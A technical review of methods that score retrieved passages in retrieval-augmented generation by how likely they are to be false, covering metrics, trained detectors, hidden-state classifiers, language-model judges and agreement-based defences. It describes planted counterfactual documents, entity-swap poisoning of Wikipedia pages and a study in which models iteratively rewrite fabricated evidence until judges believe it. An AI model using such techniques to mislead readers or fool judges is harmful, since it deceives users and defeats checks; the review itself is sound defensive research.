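# Scoring retrieved documents by how likely they are to be wrong

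## Background: relevant passages that are false

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives documents from a search before it answers a question. The documents add to the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. RAG lets a chatbot answer from a company's internal files or from this morning's news, and people can check the answer against its sources. But the answer also depends on the search results. When a document is on topic but false, the model may repeat the error, and can answer less accurately than it would have with no documents.

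To catch relevant but false documents before the model answers, some methods estimate how likely each document is to be wrong, then drop the suspect ones, attach warnings to them or reduce their weight. "Likely to be wrong" can mean several things, and published tests often measure different ones under the same name.

### From question to answer

Software first cuts the document collection into passages, typically about a paragraph long, and indexes them. When a question arrives, a search scores the passages for relevance and returns the few that score highest. A program puts these and the question into a prompt, and a language model, which researchers call the reader, writes the answer.

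Suppose someone asks when the Vellmoor Bridge, an invented bridge in an invented town, opened to traffic. The true answer is 1931. The search returns five passages:

- A: "The Vellmoor Bridge opened to traffic on 4 May 1931."
- B: "The Vellmoor Bridge opened to traffic on 4 May 1913."
- C: "Work on the Vellmoor Bridge began in 1927, and riveters finished the main span in autumn 1930."
- D: "The Vellmoor Bridge, which opened in 1931, is the longest bridge in the country." (It is the third longest.)
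- E: "Vellmoor holds its cattle fair every September."

B is a counterfactual passage: it is relevant to the question and gives a false answer. Someone copied A and swapped two digits.

The search can barely distinguish A from B. BM25, a standard word-matching method, scores a passage by adding up the words it shares with the question, giving rare words extra weight and correcting for length (*AB-RAG*, 2026). The question contains no year, so A and B share the same words with it, have the same length and get identical scores. Dense retrieval turns the question and each passage into vectors and measures how close they are, and swapping two digits should barely move a passage's vector. Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question and one passage together, but it also outputs a relevance score.

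Commercial web search engines weigh a page's authority and freshness as well as its relevance (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Research*), so a false page on an obscure site may rank lower. Dense retrievers also have a bias that comes from the language models inside them. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, compared pairs of one-sentence passages that differed only in the answer. In all eight retrievers, the more strongly the underlying model predicted the well-known answer, the more the retriever favoured the passage containing it (correlations of 0.21 to 0.52). This bias might push B down the list if the bridge is famous, but it pushes the outdated passage up when a fact has changed since training.

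Style can easily outweigh both effects. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) wrote short false documents that repeated the name in the question, and compared each with a true sentence placed among eight unrelated ones. The retrievers preferred the false document every time. The test was designed to favor the false documents, so it doesn't estimate how often they would rank higher in ordinary use, but it shows that truth counted for very little in the ranking. Stronger search doesn't obviously help either. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) looked at passages without the correct answer and found that the higher-ranked ones were more likely to make a reader model answer when it should have declined. Adding a reranker made the passages in the top five places more distracting in this way.

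A scoring step would sit between the search and the prompt. Shi and colleagues call this stage "information filtering" and define it as passing on only the most relevant and reliable evidence, but the document-selection methods they review there mostly rank by relevance and usefulness to the question. In the bridge example, the step would score all five passages and, if it worked, mark passage B as suspect.

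### Three quantities that share the name "confidence"

What should the step estimate? The table shows the figures a well-informed judge might give the five passages, assuming the reader has never heard of the bridge and sees each passage alone.

| Passage | Chance it is irrelevant | Chance it contains something false | Chance the reader gives a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (opened 1931) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
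| B (opened 1913) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| C (span finished 1930) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| D (opened 1931, "longest") | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| E (cattle fair) | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Keeping the three passages least likely to be irrelevant gives the reader A, B and D, including the counterfactual one. Keeping the three least likely to be false gives it A, C and E. This drops D, which has the right year but also an irrelevant boast, and keeps C, which is true but may lead the reader to answer 1930. Keeping the three least likely to cause the reader to make an error gives A, D and E, so A is the only passage that all three filters keep.

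The columns disagree because they depend on different things. Irrelevance depends on the passage and the question, and falsity depends on the passage and the facts. The chance of a wrong answer depends on the question, the passage and the reader. For example, B might not mislead a reader that already had the information about 1931.

Published methods use the word "confidence" for several different things. In *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to give each passage a "confidence" score that measures relevance. The retrieval counts as "Correct" when at least one passage scores above an upper cut-off. For one of their datasets, they used passages from the Wikipedia page on the question's subject as positive training examples and other search results as negative ones. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective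 Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise describes the output as a relevance score from −1 to 1, with an upper cut-off of 0.59 on that dataset. A passage from an altered copy of the right page should therefore clear the cut-off easily, even if the alteration made it false.

Other titles can be misread in the same way. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) offer a statistical guarantee about whether retrieved text comes from the right source document. In *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026), confidence means the chance that the search found anything relevant. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) has a model judge whether a document holds enough information to answer the question, and B passes this test as easily as A does. The prompt in *NOVA* (2026) explicitly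 defines a "highly relevant" passage as one that gives an answer, correct or not.

*CrAM* (2024) defines credibility as the probability that a document contains no misinformation, so a credibility score is one minus the value in the middle column of the table. This score needs careful interpretation because a passage can contain an error and still be right about the question, as D shows.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata, 2025) aims to estimate the reader's chance of error, and it includes a real example similar to passage C. Asked who sings "Does He Love You" with Reba McEntire, a reader correctly answered Linda Davis when given a passage about the song. When given a passage about McEntire's later album of duets, it answered Trisha Yearwood, who sings on a different track. The album passage could cause this error without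 misstating anything.

A relevance score can be a poor proxy for the reader's chance of error. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical RAG system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The developers wanted to skip retrieval whenever the similarity score was low, but found that the score did not predict when retrieval would help the answer.

### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Passage B is counterfactual, meaning that it contradicts the facts. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) use the word this way in *Why So Gullible?*. They replaced the right answer in documents with a random name of the same type (Kobe Bryant for Michael Jordan, for example) and called the result counterfactual noise. They objected that most earlier systems classified documents only as relevant or irrelevant, with no category for relevant documents that are wrong.

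In work on cause and effect, a counterfactual test changes an input to see whether the output changes. We can test B by removing it from the prompt and running the reader again. If the answer changes from 1913 to 1931, B caused the error. Amiraz and colleagues mention this comparison, with and without the passage, as one way to measure distraction.

The test works equally well on true passages. Removing A might also change the answer, from right to wrong. A large change therefore shows that a passage has influence, but we need separate evidence to tell whether that influence is good or bad. Some experiments involve both meanings at once by planting a counterfactual passage and comparing the reader's answers with the original and the altered text.

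### Measuring a score

A score is well calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if 50 passages each have a credibility score of 0.8, the score is calibrated at that level if 40 of them are free of error and overconfident if only 30 are.

Precision and recall describe a yes-or-no decision. Suppose that 20 passages out of 100 are false, and that a detector flags 16, of which 12 are false. Its precision is 12/16, or 75%, and its recall is 12/20, or 60%. The two can differ widely. When a quarter of the documents were counterfactual, the trained detector of Hong and colleagues had a precision of 96% and a recall of 65%, so few of its flags were wrong, but it missed about a third of the counterfactual documents. GPT-3.5, prompted to find the counterfactual documents itself, had a precision of 32% and a recall of 51%.

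Precision also depends on how common false passages are. GPT-3.5's precision rose from 21% to 43% as the share of altered documents rose from 15% to 35%. If the trained detector kept its recall and false-alarm rate in a collection where one document in a hundred is false, its precision would drop from 96% to about 41%, and most of what it flagged would be true. Experiments that plant falsehoods in a quarter of the documents therefore show higher precision than a detector would have where falsehoods are rarer.

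AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It doesn't require a cut-off, and random ranking gives 0.5. Suppose a detector gives two false passages risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three true passages 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The false passage has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one false and one true passage, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The positive case is a relevant passage in *MAM-AI*, a successful search in *The Magnitude Mirage*, and a wrong answer in Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata, so their AUROC figures are not comparable.

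A detector can also have a good AUROC and poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving every risk score changes the calibration but leaves the ranking, and so the AUROC, the same. If one passage in five is false, a detector that gives every passage a risk of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. *EviCast* (2026) cites a similar finding by Zhu and colleagues, that better calibration does not necessarily improve failure prediction. Ranking is enough for keeping the best three passages. A rule such as "drop anything with a credibility below 0.5" needs a calibrated score, because otherwise 0.5 may not mean an even chance that the passage is true.

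Exact match is the percentage of the reader's answers that are identical to a reference answer, ignoring case, punctuation and articles. With the reference "1931", the answers "1931.", "May 1931", "1913" and "I don't know" score 25%. The metric is too strict. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata note that "5" does not match "five", and they use a language model as the grader instead. Amiraz and colleagues accept any answer that contains the reference, which would raise the score in the example above to 50%, but their rule would also accept the wrong answer "1913, not 1931".

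### What a fair test of filtering reports

A filter that deletes every passage may look excellent on questions with a planted false passage, because the false passage can no longer do any harm. But the filter also deletes the useful passages that retrieval is meant to provide. Accuracy with misleading passages should therefore be reported alongside accuracy with clean ones.

A system's accuracy with clean passages can fail to show how often false ones mislead it. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen et al., 2026) tested fifteen systems, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, on passages altered so that one assertion supported a wrong answer. It measured how often each system adopted that answer on questions it had answered correctly without documents. On one trivia dataset, the seven commercial systems did so about 10% of the time when their instructions let them rely on their own knowledge, and about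 22% when the instructions told them to prioritize the documents. Their average accuracy with clean passages differed by only 0.1 points between the two instructions.

Reliance on misleading context means how much more often a model gives a false answer because a passage supports it. Measuring it requires the model's accuracy without retrieval as a baseline. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of questions correctly with no passages and 42.0% after reading misleading ones. Without the first figure, the second could be explained by the model not knowing the answers.

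Fasolino (2026) withdrew the clean baseline published in an earlier version of *In RAG We Trust?* because it contained a corrupted passage. The formula that set the number of altered passages could never return zero. The new experiment used only one 8-billion-parameter model and 37 distinct questions. The model was right 83.7% of the time with no passages and 77.6% of the time with clean ones. When given true passages on unrelated topics, it declined every question because its instructions were to answer only from the passages. If a filter removes the useful passages from such a system, the model will refuse to answer, even to questions it could answer correctly without passages.

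A test must report how often the system declines to answer, as well as how often it answers falsely. The grading prompt in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) marks "I don't know" as incorrect, so a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer such as 1913. If a test counts only false answers, a system that refuses every question gets a perfect score. False answers and refusals can also overlap. In Fasolino's experiment, 57.6% of the answers that repeated a planted value also declined to commit to it.

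*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) has a nearly exemplary design. Three small reader models received the same questions with passages that were supportive, partly degraded, missing the evidence or misleading, and with no passages at all. In the misleading condition, one altered passage appeared alongside four that contained no answer, so only declining counted as correct. When told to decline if the passages were insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing and 41.6% when it was misleading. Declining whenever an answer conflicted with the one the model gave from memory cut the 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers that good passages supported.

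## Scores from reading the passage: trained detectors and language-model judges

The most direct way to estimate whether a passage is false is to have a model read it. One approach trains a small classifier on passages that people have labelled as genuine or altered. Another uses a general-purpose language model as a judge and asks it to rate how credible a passage is. Neither needs a second source to check against, which reduces the work involved but makes it unclear how they could detect a false passage.

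### A detector trained on altered documents

Hong and colleagues built an early trained detector and added it to their main reader, Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD). FiD's encoder turns each document, paired with the question, into vectors, and its decoder writes the answer from all the vectors together. The detector is a single layer of artificial neurons that takes one document's encoding and outputs the probability that the document has false content planted in it. The researchers thought one layer would be enough because the encoder already provides the information the detector needs.

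They trained all the parts together to minimize the sum of three losses:

- The answering loss is low when the decoder gives the reference answer a high probability.
- The classification loss is low when the detector's probability for each document is close to the correct label.
- The contrastive loss compares documents retrieved for the same question. It is −log(S₁/S₂), where S₁ adds up e^p over the altered documents, S₂ adds it up over all of them, and p is the detector's score.

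If one document in five is altered and the detector gives all five a score of 0.5, the altered one has a 20% share of the total and the contrastive loss is 1.61. If the detector instead gives the altered one 0.9 and the others 0.1, the share rises to 36% and the loss falls to 1.03. The contrastive loss is included because most documents are genuine, so a detector can do fairly well on the classification loss by calling nearly everything genuine. Adding the contrastive loss raised FiD's average exact match by 1.3 points, but with 256 test questions that is only about three more correct answers at each level of contamination.

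FiD still receives all the documents, but training the detector changes their encodings, which gives the decoder some information about the detector's predictions. GPT-3.5 was available only through an interface, so the researchers wrote the detector's predictions into its prompt. They also tried GPT-3.5 without the detector, telling it to find and ignore the altered documents itself.

The false documents came in two kinds. One was made by the random name swap described earlier, known as an entity swap. It leaves the rest of the document unchanged, so the new name can conflict with other details. One document said that Patrick Denham founded Victoria's Secret, and then mentioned his wife, Gaye Raymond. In a sample of swapped documents, 27.5% had mismatches like this. A swap can also leave the document true, for instance by replacing Samuel Clemens with Mark Twain.

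Hong and colleagues had language models rewrite the documents to get more natural falsehoods, and called the result MacNoise. Each rewritten document had to stay relevant to the question, keep roughly the same length and stop supporting the right answer. Sometimes the model changed a few words, rewrote the whole document or added sentences to justify the new answer. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the training documents, and the stronger GPT-4 wrote the test documents.

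The table gives exact-match scores on 256 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Without any documents, FiD scored 12.1 and GPT-3.5 scored 32.0.

| Reader and type of false document | 0% false | 15% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, entity swaps | 62.5 | 44.5 | 41.8 | 28.1 |
| FiD with detector, entity swaps | 62.5 | 51.6 | 43.0 | 38.3 |
| FiD, MacNoise | 62.5 | 50.8 | 39.1 | 28.5 |
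| FiD with detector, MacNoise | 62.5 | 52.0 | 41.4 | 30.1 |
| GPT-3.5, entity swaps | 50.4 | 40.2 | 31.3 | 22.7 |
| GPT-3.5 with detector, entity swaps | 51.2 | 42.2 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| GPT-3.5, MacNoise | 50.4 | 28.5 | 23.8 | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 with detector, MacNoise | 51.2 | 37.1 | 30.1 | 21.5 |

The detector raised scores in every condition with false documents and did not lower them when there were none. But it recovered only part of the lost accuracy. With 35% MacNoise documents, it raised GPT-3.5 from 16.0 to 21.5, still far below the 32.0 that GPT-3.5 scored without retrieval. Even at 25%, GPT-3.5 with the detector scored slightly below 32.0. It also fell short on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, scoring 61.7 at 25% and 53.1 at 35%, against 64.1 without documents. FiD scored so low without documents that even badly contaminated ones improved its results.

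### What a filter leaves behind

On MacNoise, with 25% of passages false, the trained detector had a precision of 96.6% and a recall of 63.1%. GPT-3.5, prompted to find the altered documents itself, had a precision of 26.1% and a recall of 49.9%. At these rates, deleting every flagged passage from a set of 100 would remove about 16 of the 25 false passages and about one true passage with the trained detector, compared with about 12 false and 35 true passages with GPT-3.5.

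| | Trained detector | Prompted GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| False passages deleted | 15.8 | 12.5 |
| True passages deleted | 0.6 | 35.3 |
| Passages kept | 83.7 | 52.2 |
| False passages among those kept | 9.2 (11%) | 12.5 (24%) |

The trained detector cuts the share of false passages by more than half and discards almost no true ones. GPT-3.5 discards 48 passages, 35 of them true, and lowers the false share only from 25% to 24%. Deleting 48 passages at random would leave it at 25%, so GPT-3.5's verdicts are nearly useless as a filter. Oddly, asking GPT-3.5 for these verdicts still raised its exact match on MacNoise from 23.8 to 28.5. Perhaps being told that some documents were altered made it rely more on its own knowledge, regardless of which documents it flagged.

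GPT-3.5 still did very badly when the detector left only 11% of passages false, perhaps partly because most passages don't contain an answer. In a sample of 320 documents, Hong and colleagues found only 146 that they could alter. If the sample is typical, about 46 passages in 100 give an answer. When 25 of the 100 are false, that makes 25 false answers and 21 true ones. The detector reduces this to about 9 false and 20 true. At 35% contamination, it leaves roughly 11 false answers and 10 true ones, so a reader that trusts its documents would choose between them almost at random. The share of false passages among all those retrieved can therefore make a filter look better than it is, because what matters to the reader is the share among passages that answer the question.

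### Using the reader's own hidden states

A language model computes a vector for every token (a word or part of a word) at each of its layers. These vectors, called hidden states, might hold information about whether a statement is true even when the model doesn't use it in its answer. Yu, Zhang and Feng (2024) tried to use this information in *Truth-Aware Context Selection*.

They ran statements labelled true or false through the reader and trained one simple classifier per layer to separate the two groups. They kept the five classifiers that worked best on held-out examples. For new context, each classifier outputs 1 for true or 0 for false at every position, and the average is that position's truth score. The method masks positions that score below a cut-off, so the reader can't use them when it writes. A second version scores whole sentences to avoid leaving the reader with fragments.

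Since a sentence gets five votes, its score is a multiple of 0.2. A cut-off of 0.5 keeps sentences with at least three votes, and a cut-off of 0.2 keeps those with at least one. Yu and colleagues used 0.5 on a test where half of the information was true and 0.2 on a test where four-fifths was true. Someone running a real search system wouldn't know that proportion in advance.

The first test used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions about common misconceptions. Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small open model, had to choose between a right and a wrong answer after being shown one of the benchmark's right or wrong answers as information. It usually chose the answer that agreed with this information. It answered 56.7% of questions correctly with no information, 88.8% with true information and 10.3% with false information.

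With an even mix of true and false information, several ways of filtering gave these accuracies:

| What the reader was allowed to use | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 49.1 |
| Nothing | 56.8 |
| A random half | 56.2 |
| What the model itself said was true | 56.4 |
| Tokens that passed the hidden-state classifiers | 62.5 |
| Only the true information | 72.5 |

Deleting all the information already gains 7.7 points, so the classifiers should be compared with using nothing. They added 5.7 points beyond that, about a third of what perfect filtering would have added. When the reader saw two pieces of information at once, the classifiers achieved about three-quarters of the gain that perfect filtering would have made over using nothing, though that possible gain was much smaller.

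Asking the model directly was no better than picking at random. It labeled 684 of the 817 pieces of information untrue. Classifiers that used the same model's hidden states did better, so those states contained useful information that the model's stated verdicts did not reflect. But the classifiers had also been trained on other TruthfulQA questions, and might have learned how the dataset's wrong answers tend to be worded.

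Masking protected Llama from false information but also kept it from using some true information. Among questions that Llama had answered correctly by itself, the share it still got right after seeing false information rose from 13.7% to 85.8%. Among questions it had answered wrongly, the share that true information corrected fell from 76.3% to 43.4%. On the test where four-fifths of the information was true, sentence-level masking gave a better tradeoff, with the first share rising from 12.2% to 58.7% and the second falling from 97.4% to 83.9%. Overall accuracy on that test rose only from 79.9% to 81.2%, because even a decent filter can add little when falsehoods are uncommon.

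*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) defines the task as scoring a claim from its text and the model's internal representations, with no outside evidence. Part of the appeal is speed, because looking up evidence can add hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds per claim.

### Language-model judges and ReliableRAG

A language-model judge needs no training examples. You give the model the text and ask for a score. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied this to questions that need facts from several documents, where one false fact can spoil the whole chain of reasoning.

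They score claims instead of documents. A language model first breaks each document into triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. Passage D from the bridge example would give two: (Vellmoor Bridge, opened in, 1931) and (Vellmoor Bridge, is, the longest bridge in the country). Scoring them separately makes it possible to keep the true date and drop the false claim about length, whereas a single score for the document would mean keeping or dropping both.

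A judge then gives each triple a credibility score from 0 to 10. Its instructions are to check whether the subject and object are real, then whether the relation between them holds. One example in the prompt is the claim that Albert Einstein was the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, in 1921. Einstein and the prize both exist, but Wilhelm Röntgen was the first winner, in 1901, so the claim gets 0.

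The system combines credibility with relevance to the question:

reliability = 0.4 × relevance + 0.6 × credibility

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and two triples about the bridge's opening both have a relevance of 0.8. If the judge gives the 1931 triple a credibility of 0.9 and the 1913 triple 0.2, their reliability scores are 0.86 and 0.44. If the judge's training data didn't cover the bridge and it gives both triples a credibility of 0.5, both reliability scores are 0.62.

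Another language model builds chains from the most reliable triples. At each step, the system gives the model a numbered list of candidates and the option to stop, then keeps the few chains the model rates most probable. The system also searches again at each step, using the chain so far as part of the query. The reader gets either the text of the triples or the documents they came from.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, adding one machine-written false document per question. In the "ideal" setting, they gave the system the correct scores, 10 for a Wikipedia document and 1 for a planted one. In the other setting, the model GLM-4-Flash produced the scores. The table shows exact match with Llama3-8B as the reader and triples as the context.

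| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, no false document | 49.9 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary RAG, one false document | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| Dropping documents the judge scored low | 38.6 | 23.4 | 15.3 |
| ReliableRAG without the scoring stage | 37.8 | 30.1 | 17.2 |
| ReliableRAG with the judge's scores | 40.3 | 29.9 | 19.5 |
| ReliableRAG with ideal scores | 53.4 | 45.4 | 29.1 |

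The headline results in the bottom row depend on knowing which document is false. With judge-made scores, exact match was 10 to 16 points lower. Removing the scoring stage altogether, as in the row above the judge's results, lowered it by only a further 2.5 points on HotpotQA and 2.3 on MuSiQue, and made no real difference on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Most of ReliableRAG's advantage over ordinary RAG came from breaking documents into triples and chaining them, which would probably help with such questions anyway. The judge mattered more when the reader received full documents. On HotpotQA it then raised exact match from 24.1 to 32.3, but ideal scores raised it to 55.1.

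GLM-4-Flash was much better at judging documents than triples, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.67. Some of that difference arises because the test penalizes the judge for giving high scores to any true statements in a planted document. But a short triple also gives a judge very little information beyond its own memory.

Would a stronger judge help? Jiang and colleagues tried two in a simplified system that gives the reader 20 triples and skips the chains. They described the differences between judges as relatively small, but set beside the results with no scores and with ideal scores they look substantial:

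| Source of the scores | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 23.7 | 13.4 |
| GLM-4-Flash | 34.4 | 23.7 | 15.7 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 38.4 | 27.4 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 41.3 | 30.1 | 20.4 |
| Ideal | 47.5 | 30.8 | 22.8 |

GLM-4-Flash closed about a quarter of the gap on HotpotQA and MuSiQue and none of it on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B closed between two-thirds and nine-tenths. This is the best evidence here that judges are improving, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is well behind the strongest models of late 2026. But all three datasets draw on Wikipedia, which makes up a lot of language models' training data, so a better judge may simply have memorized more of it.

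A small trial with real web pages found almost no gain from rating documents' trustworthiness. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave the open model gpt-oss-20b ten Google results for each TruthfulQA question. It answered 82.60% correctly, and 85.03% after they pointed out where the documents disagreed and let it answer again. When a model first rated how trustworthy each document was, accuracy rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%, roughly one more correct answer on a benchmark of about 800 questions.

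Liu and colleagues also found that Gemini-3.5-Flash could detect whether a set of MacNoise documents disagreed about a claim, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.92 and 0.94. This is an easier task than the one on which GPT-3.5 scored 0.34 at 25% contamination, because a model can detect that one passage gives 1931 and another 1913 without determining which is right. Methods that score documents based on such disagreements are a separate family.

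### Can a judge check what it doesn't know?

The main objection to these methods is circularity. ReliableRAG prompts the judge for a verdict "based on your internal knowledge, reasoning, and inference". If that knowledge includes the Vellmoor Bridge's opening date, a reader with the same knowledge could have answered without a search. Otherwise, passages A and B look equally good. The judge would therefore be most useful where retrieval is least needed. It could also do harm when a fact has changed since training, by rejecting the up-to-date passage and keeping the old one.

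In Truth-Aware Context Selection, for example, the drop from 76.3% to 43.4% was on questions that the reader couldn't answer by itself and for which the information it received was true. Retrieval is meant to help with these questions, and the filter removed over two-fifths of the benefit.

A language-model judge can lack much of the knowledge it needs. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested language models on 115 questions about law that postdated their training. Without retrieval, ChatGPT 5.1 scored between 0.18 and 0.21 out of 1 for its legal reasoning and for applying the right version of the law. With retrieval from a curated collection of statutes, scores on every measure were between 0.78 and 0.88. The models answered questions and did not judge passages, but a judge that is so often wrong about current law is poorly equipped to reject a passage that misstates it.

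Direct tests disagree on whether models get worse at fact-checking claims from after their training cut-off. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports a significant drop, but in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), GPT-4o judged 80.45% of later claims correctly, against 72.57% of earlier ones. OpenAI may have updated the model with later data, but that wouldn't explain why Llama 3.1 8B, whose downloadable weights are fixed, also improved, from 63.33% to 68.55%. The later claims may have been easier, or more of them may have been false, which would favour a model that tends to answer "false".

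One reason is that recognising an error takes less knowledge than supplying the right answer. You can reject 1613 as the opening year of a steel suspension bridge without knowing the real year. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often this might apply. It sorted 240 machine-written false claims by the basis for judging each one, using events that GPT-4o-mini reported knowing nothing specific about. General knowledge was the basis for 122 claims, though it doesn't guarantee a right verdict. Only one claim rested on recalling a specific fact. Another 108 had no basis for judgement, and a claim that changed 1931 to 1913 would fall in this group.

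The other reply is that text carries signs of falsehood apart from its content, such as an odd style, self-contradiction or a disreputable source. Hong and colleagues' results are good evidence that a detector can use signs like these. FiD could answer only 12.1% of the questions from memory, yet its detector caught 63% of the MacNoise documents and was almost never wrong when it flagged one. GPT-3.5 had far more knowledge stored, yet its flags were hardly more accurate than chance. FiD's detector also scored each document separately, so it must have used something in the text rather than comparisons between documents.

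The detectors may be picking up on something that has little to do with truth. Language models wrote all the false documents in MacNoise, while the genuine ones kept their original wording, so a detector could do well by spotting machine-written prose. Hong and colleagues trained one detector on entity swaps in Natural Questions and found that it also worked on swaps in TriviaQA, which they took as a sign that it wasn't relying on shortcuts. But swapping names the same way probably leaves the same traces whatever the question is about. They also found that a detector had to be trained on both swaps and MacNoise to handle both, as you'd expect if it had learned to recognise the tampering.

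A useful control would have the same language model rewrite true documents without changing any facts. If the detector flagged those too, it would be detecting the rewriting. ReliableRAG also needs this control, because GLM-4-Flash both wrote its false documents and was the main judge.

Style also seems to explain some of the success with real misinformation. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the credibility of 490 false claims collected by fact-checkers and 466 news items from the Associated Press and NPR, on a scale from 1 to 7. The models rated the news items 2.1 to 2.4 points higher on average. The two open models tested can't have memorised the fact-checks, because all the items date from September 2024 or later, after those models were released.

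Kanaan and colleagues suspect that the models recognised familiar names and phrasings instead of reasoning about the claims. Their data suggest that the claims themselves were unfamiliar, since at most 5% of the fact-checked claims from 2024 had even a loosely similar predecessor from 2023. But the formats did recur, such as made-up quotations and videos that supposedly show some event. Learning what viral rumours look like is useful, but it won't help a judge spot a wrong date in an encyclopedia entry.

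The two open models did much worse at separating machine-written stories about recent events from official guidance, with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.76. Two people checked 150 of the stories, judged 114 to be true and found none that was verifiably false. The models therefore had little falsehood to detect, and their low scores don't show that they miss new falsehoods.

In a separate exercise, Kanaan and colleagues did find a marker of deceptive intent. When they asked models for misinformation, the text contained about one to two vague phrases per paragraph, such as "many residents" and "some experts". Neutral text from the same models had none. Such vagueness makes a claim harder to check, so a judge could sensibly look for it, although it is easy to edit out.

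Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such editing in *The Facade of Truth*. They took false claims that subtly distorted news stories, had GPT-4.1 invent supporting evidence, and had other models rate their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. GPT-5's average rating was 1.94 with no evidence and fell to 1.72 with a first draft of the evidence. One copy of GPT-4.1 then checked the draft for conflicts with well-known facts, and another rewrote it to remove them. GPT-5's average rose to 3.57 after one round of this editing and 3.91 after three.

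Style and consistency can reveal careless falsehoods, but they stop working once someone uses a judge to revise the text. Careful reasoning didn't protect Qwen-turbo, whose belief in the same claims reached 4.05 when it reasoned step by step and 3.36 when it didn't, perhaps because it treated the evidence's consistency as a sign of truth. Wan and colleagues reduced the effect by having another model describe the intent behind the evidence and putting that description first. When GPT-4.1 wrote the description, GPT-5's belief fell to 2.81. However, their main results cover only false claims, and such a warning might make a reader doubt true ones just as much.

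Provenance is harder to fake than style, and it could separate passages A and B if one came from the bridge authority and the other from an anonymous forum. ReliableRAG's ideal scores are in effect provenance scores, since they depend only on whether a document came from Wikipedia or was planted. On HotpotQA, ReliableRAG did 13 points better with these scores than with the judge's, which shows how much perfect knowledge of sources would help there. Real sources are harder to sort into reliable and unreliable. *AuthorityBench* (2026) describes recent attempts to make language models sensitive to source quality, including fine-tuning them on labels for a source's authority.

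Models can also misjudge authority. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. It then reread the search results and switched to the wrong answer, explaining that "multiple authoritative documents" said chewing gum was illegal.

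## Scores from agreement among documents and sources

A judge that reads only passage B can check the 1913 opening date only against its own memory, but other documents provide outside evidence. If a newspaper archive, an engineering survey and the bridge authority all date the opening to 1931, B is probably wrong, and a program can detect this by comparing the dates, without any other information about bridges.

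This works because the bridge has one true opening year and many possible false ones. People who know the year will all write 1931, while people who get it wrong by accident will mostly write different wrong years. Agreement is therefore evidence of truth, provided the errors are independent.

### Searching again with different questions

A single search may return too few documents to compare, or several passages from the same page. In *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Weller, Khan and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 for about ten "wildly diverse" questions with the same answer as the original, and ran a search for each. If someone alters Barack Obama's birthplace in his Wikipedia article, a question that leads to his mother's article may still find the correct birthplace. GPT-3's questions did not always keep the same answer. For "In which year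 did Picasso die?", one new question asked about the cause of death. This does little harm, because the question-answering model still answers the original question and uses the new searches only for their passages.

The method then keeps the reader's first answer if it appears in more than five of the 100 passages retrieved for the original question. Otherwise, the reader answers again from each new set of passages, and the method takes a majority vote among the answers that pass the same test.

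Weller and colleagues simulated an attack by swapping entities throughout the Wikipedia pages retrieved for the original question. They used only questions that the reader model had answered correctly before the attack, so exact match started at 100. Altering one page cut FiD's exact match on Natural Questions to 50.1. On TriviaQA, with 100 pages altered, the defence raised exact match from 13.8 to 33.2. Its largest gain on Natural Questions was 14 points.

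These gains depend on the attacker not expecting the extra searches. Weller and colleagues also warn that the method will help less with obscure subjects, which few pages mention, and the Vellmoor Bridge is probably one of those. The count is also crude, because six passages from one altered page pass the test as easily as six from unrelated pages.

### The weight a source deserves

Counting how many sources agree gives a careless blog the same weight as a careful archive. To do better, we need to know how much more the archive's answer should count.

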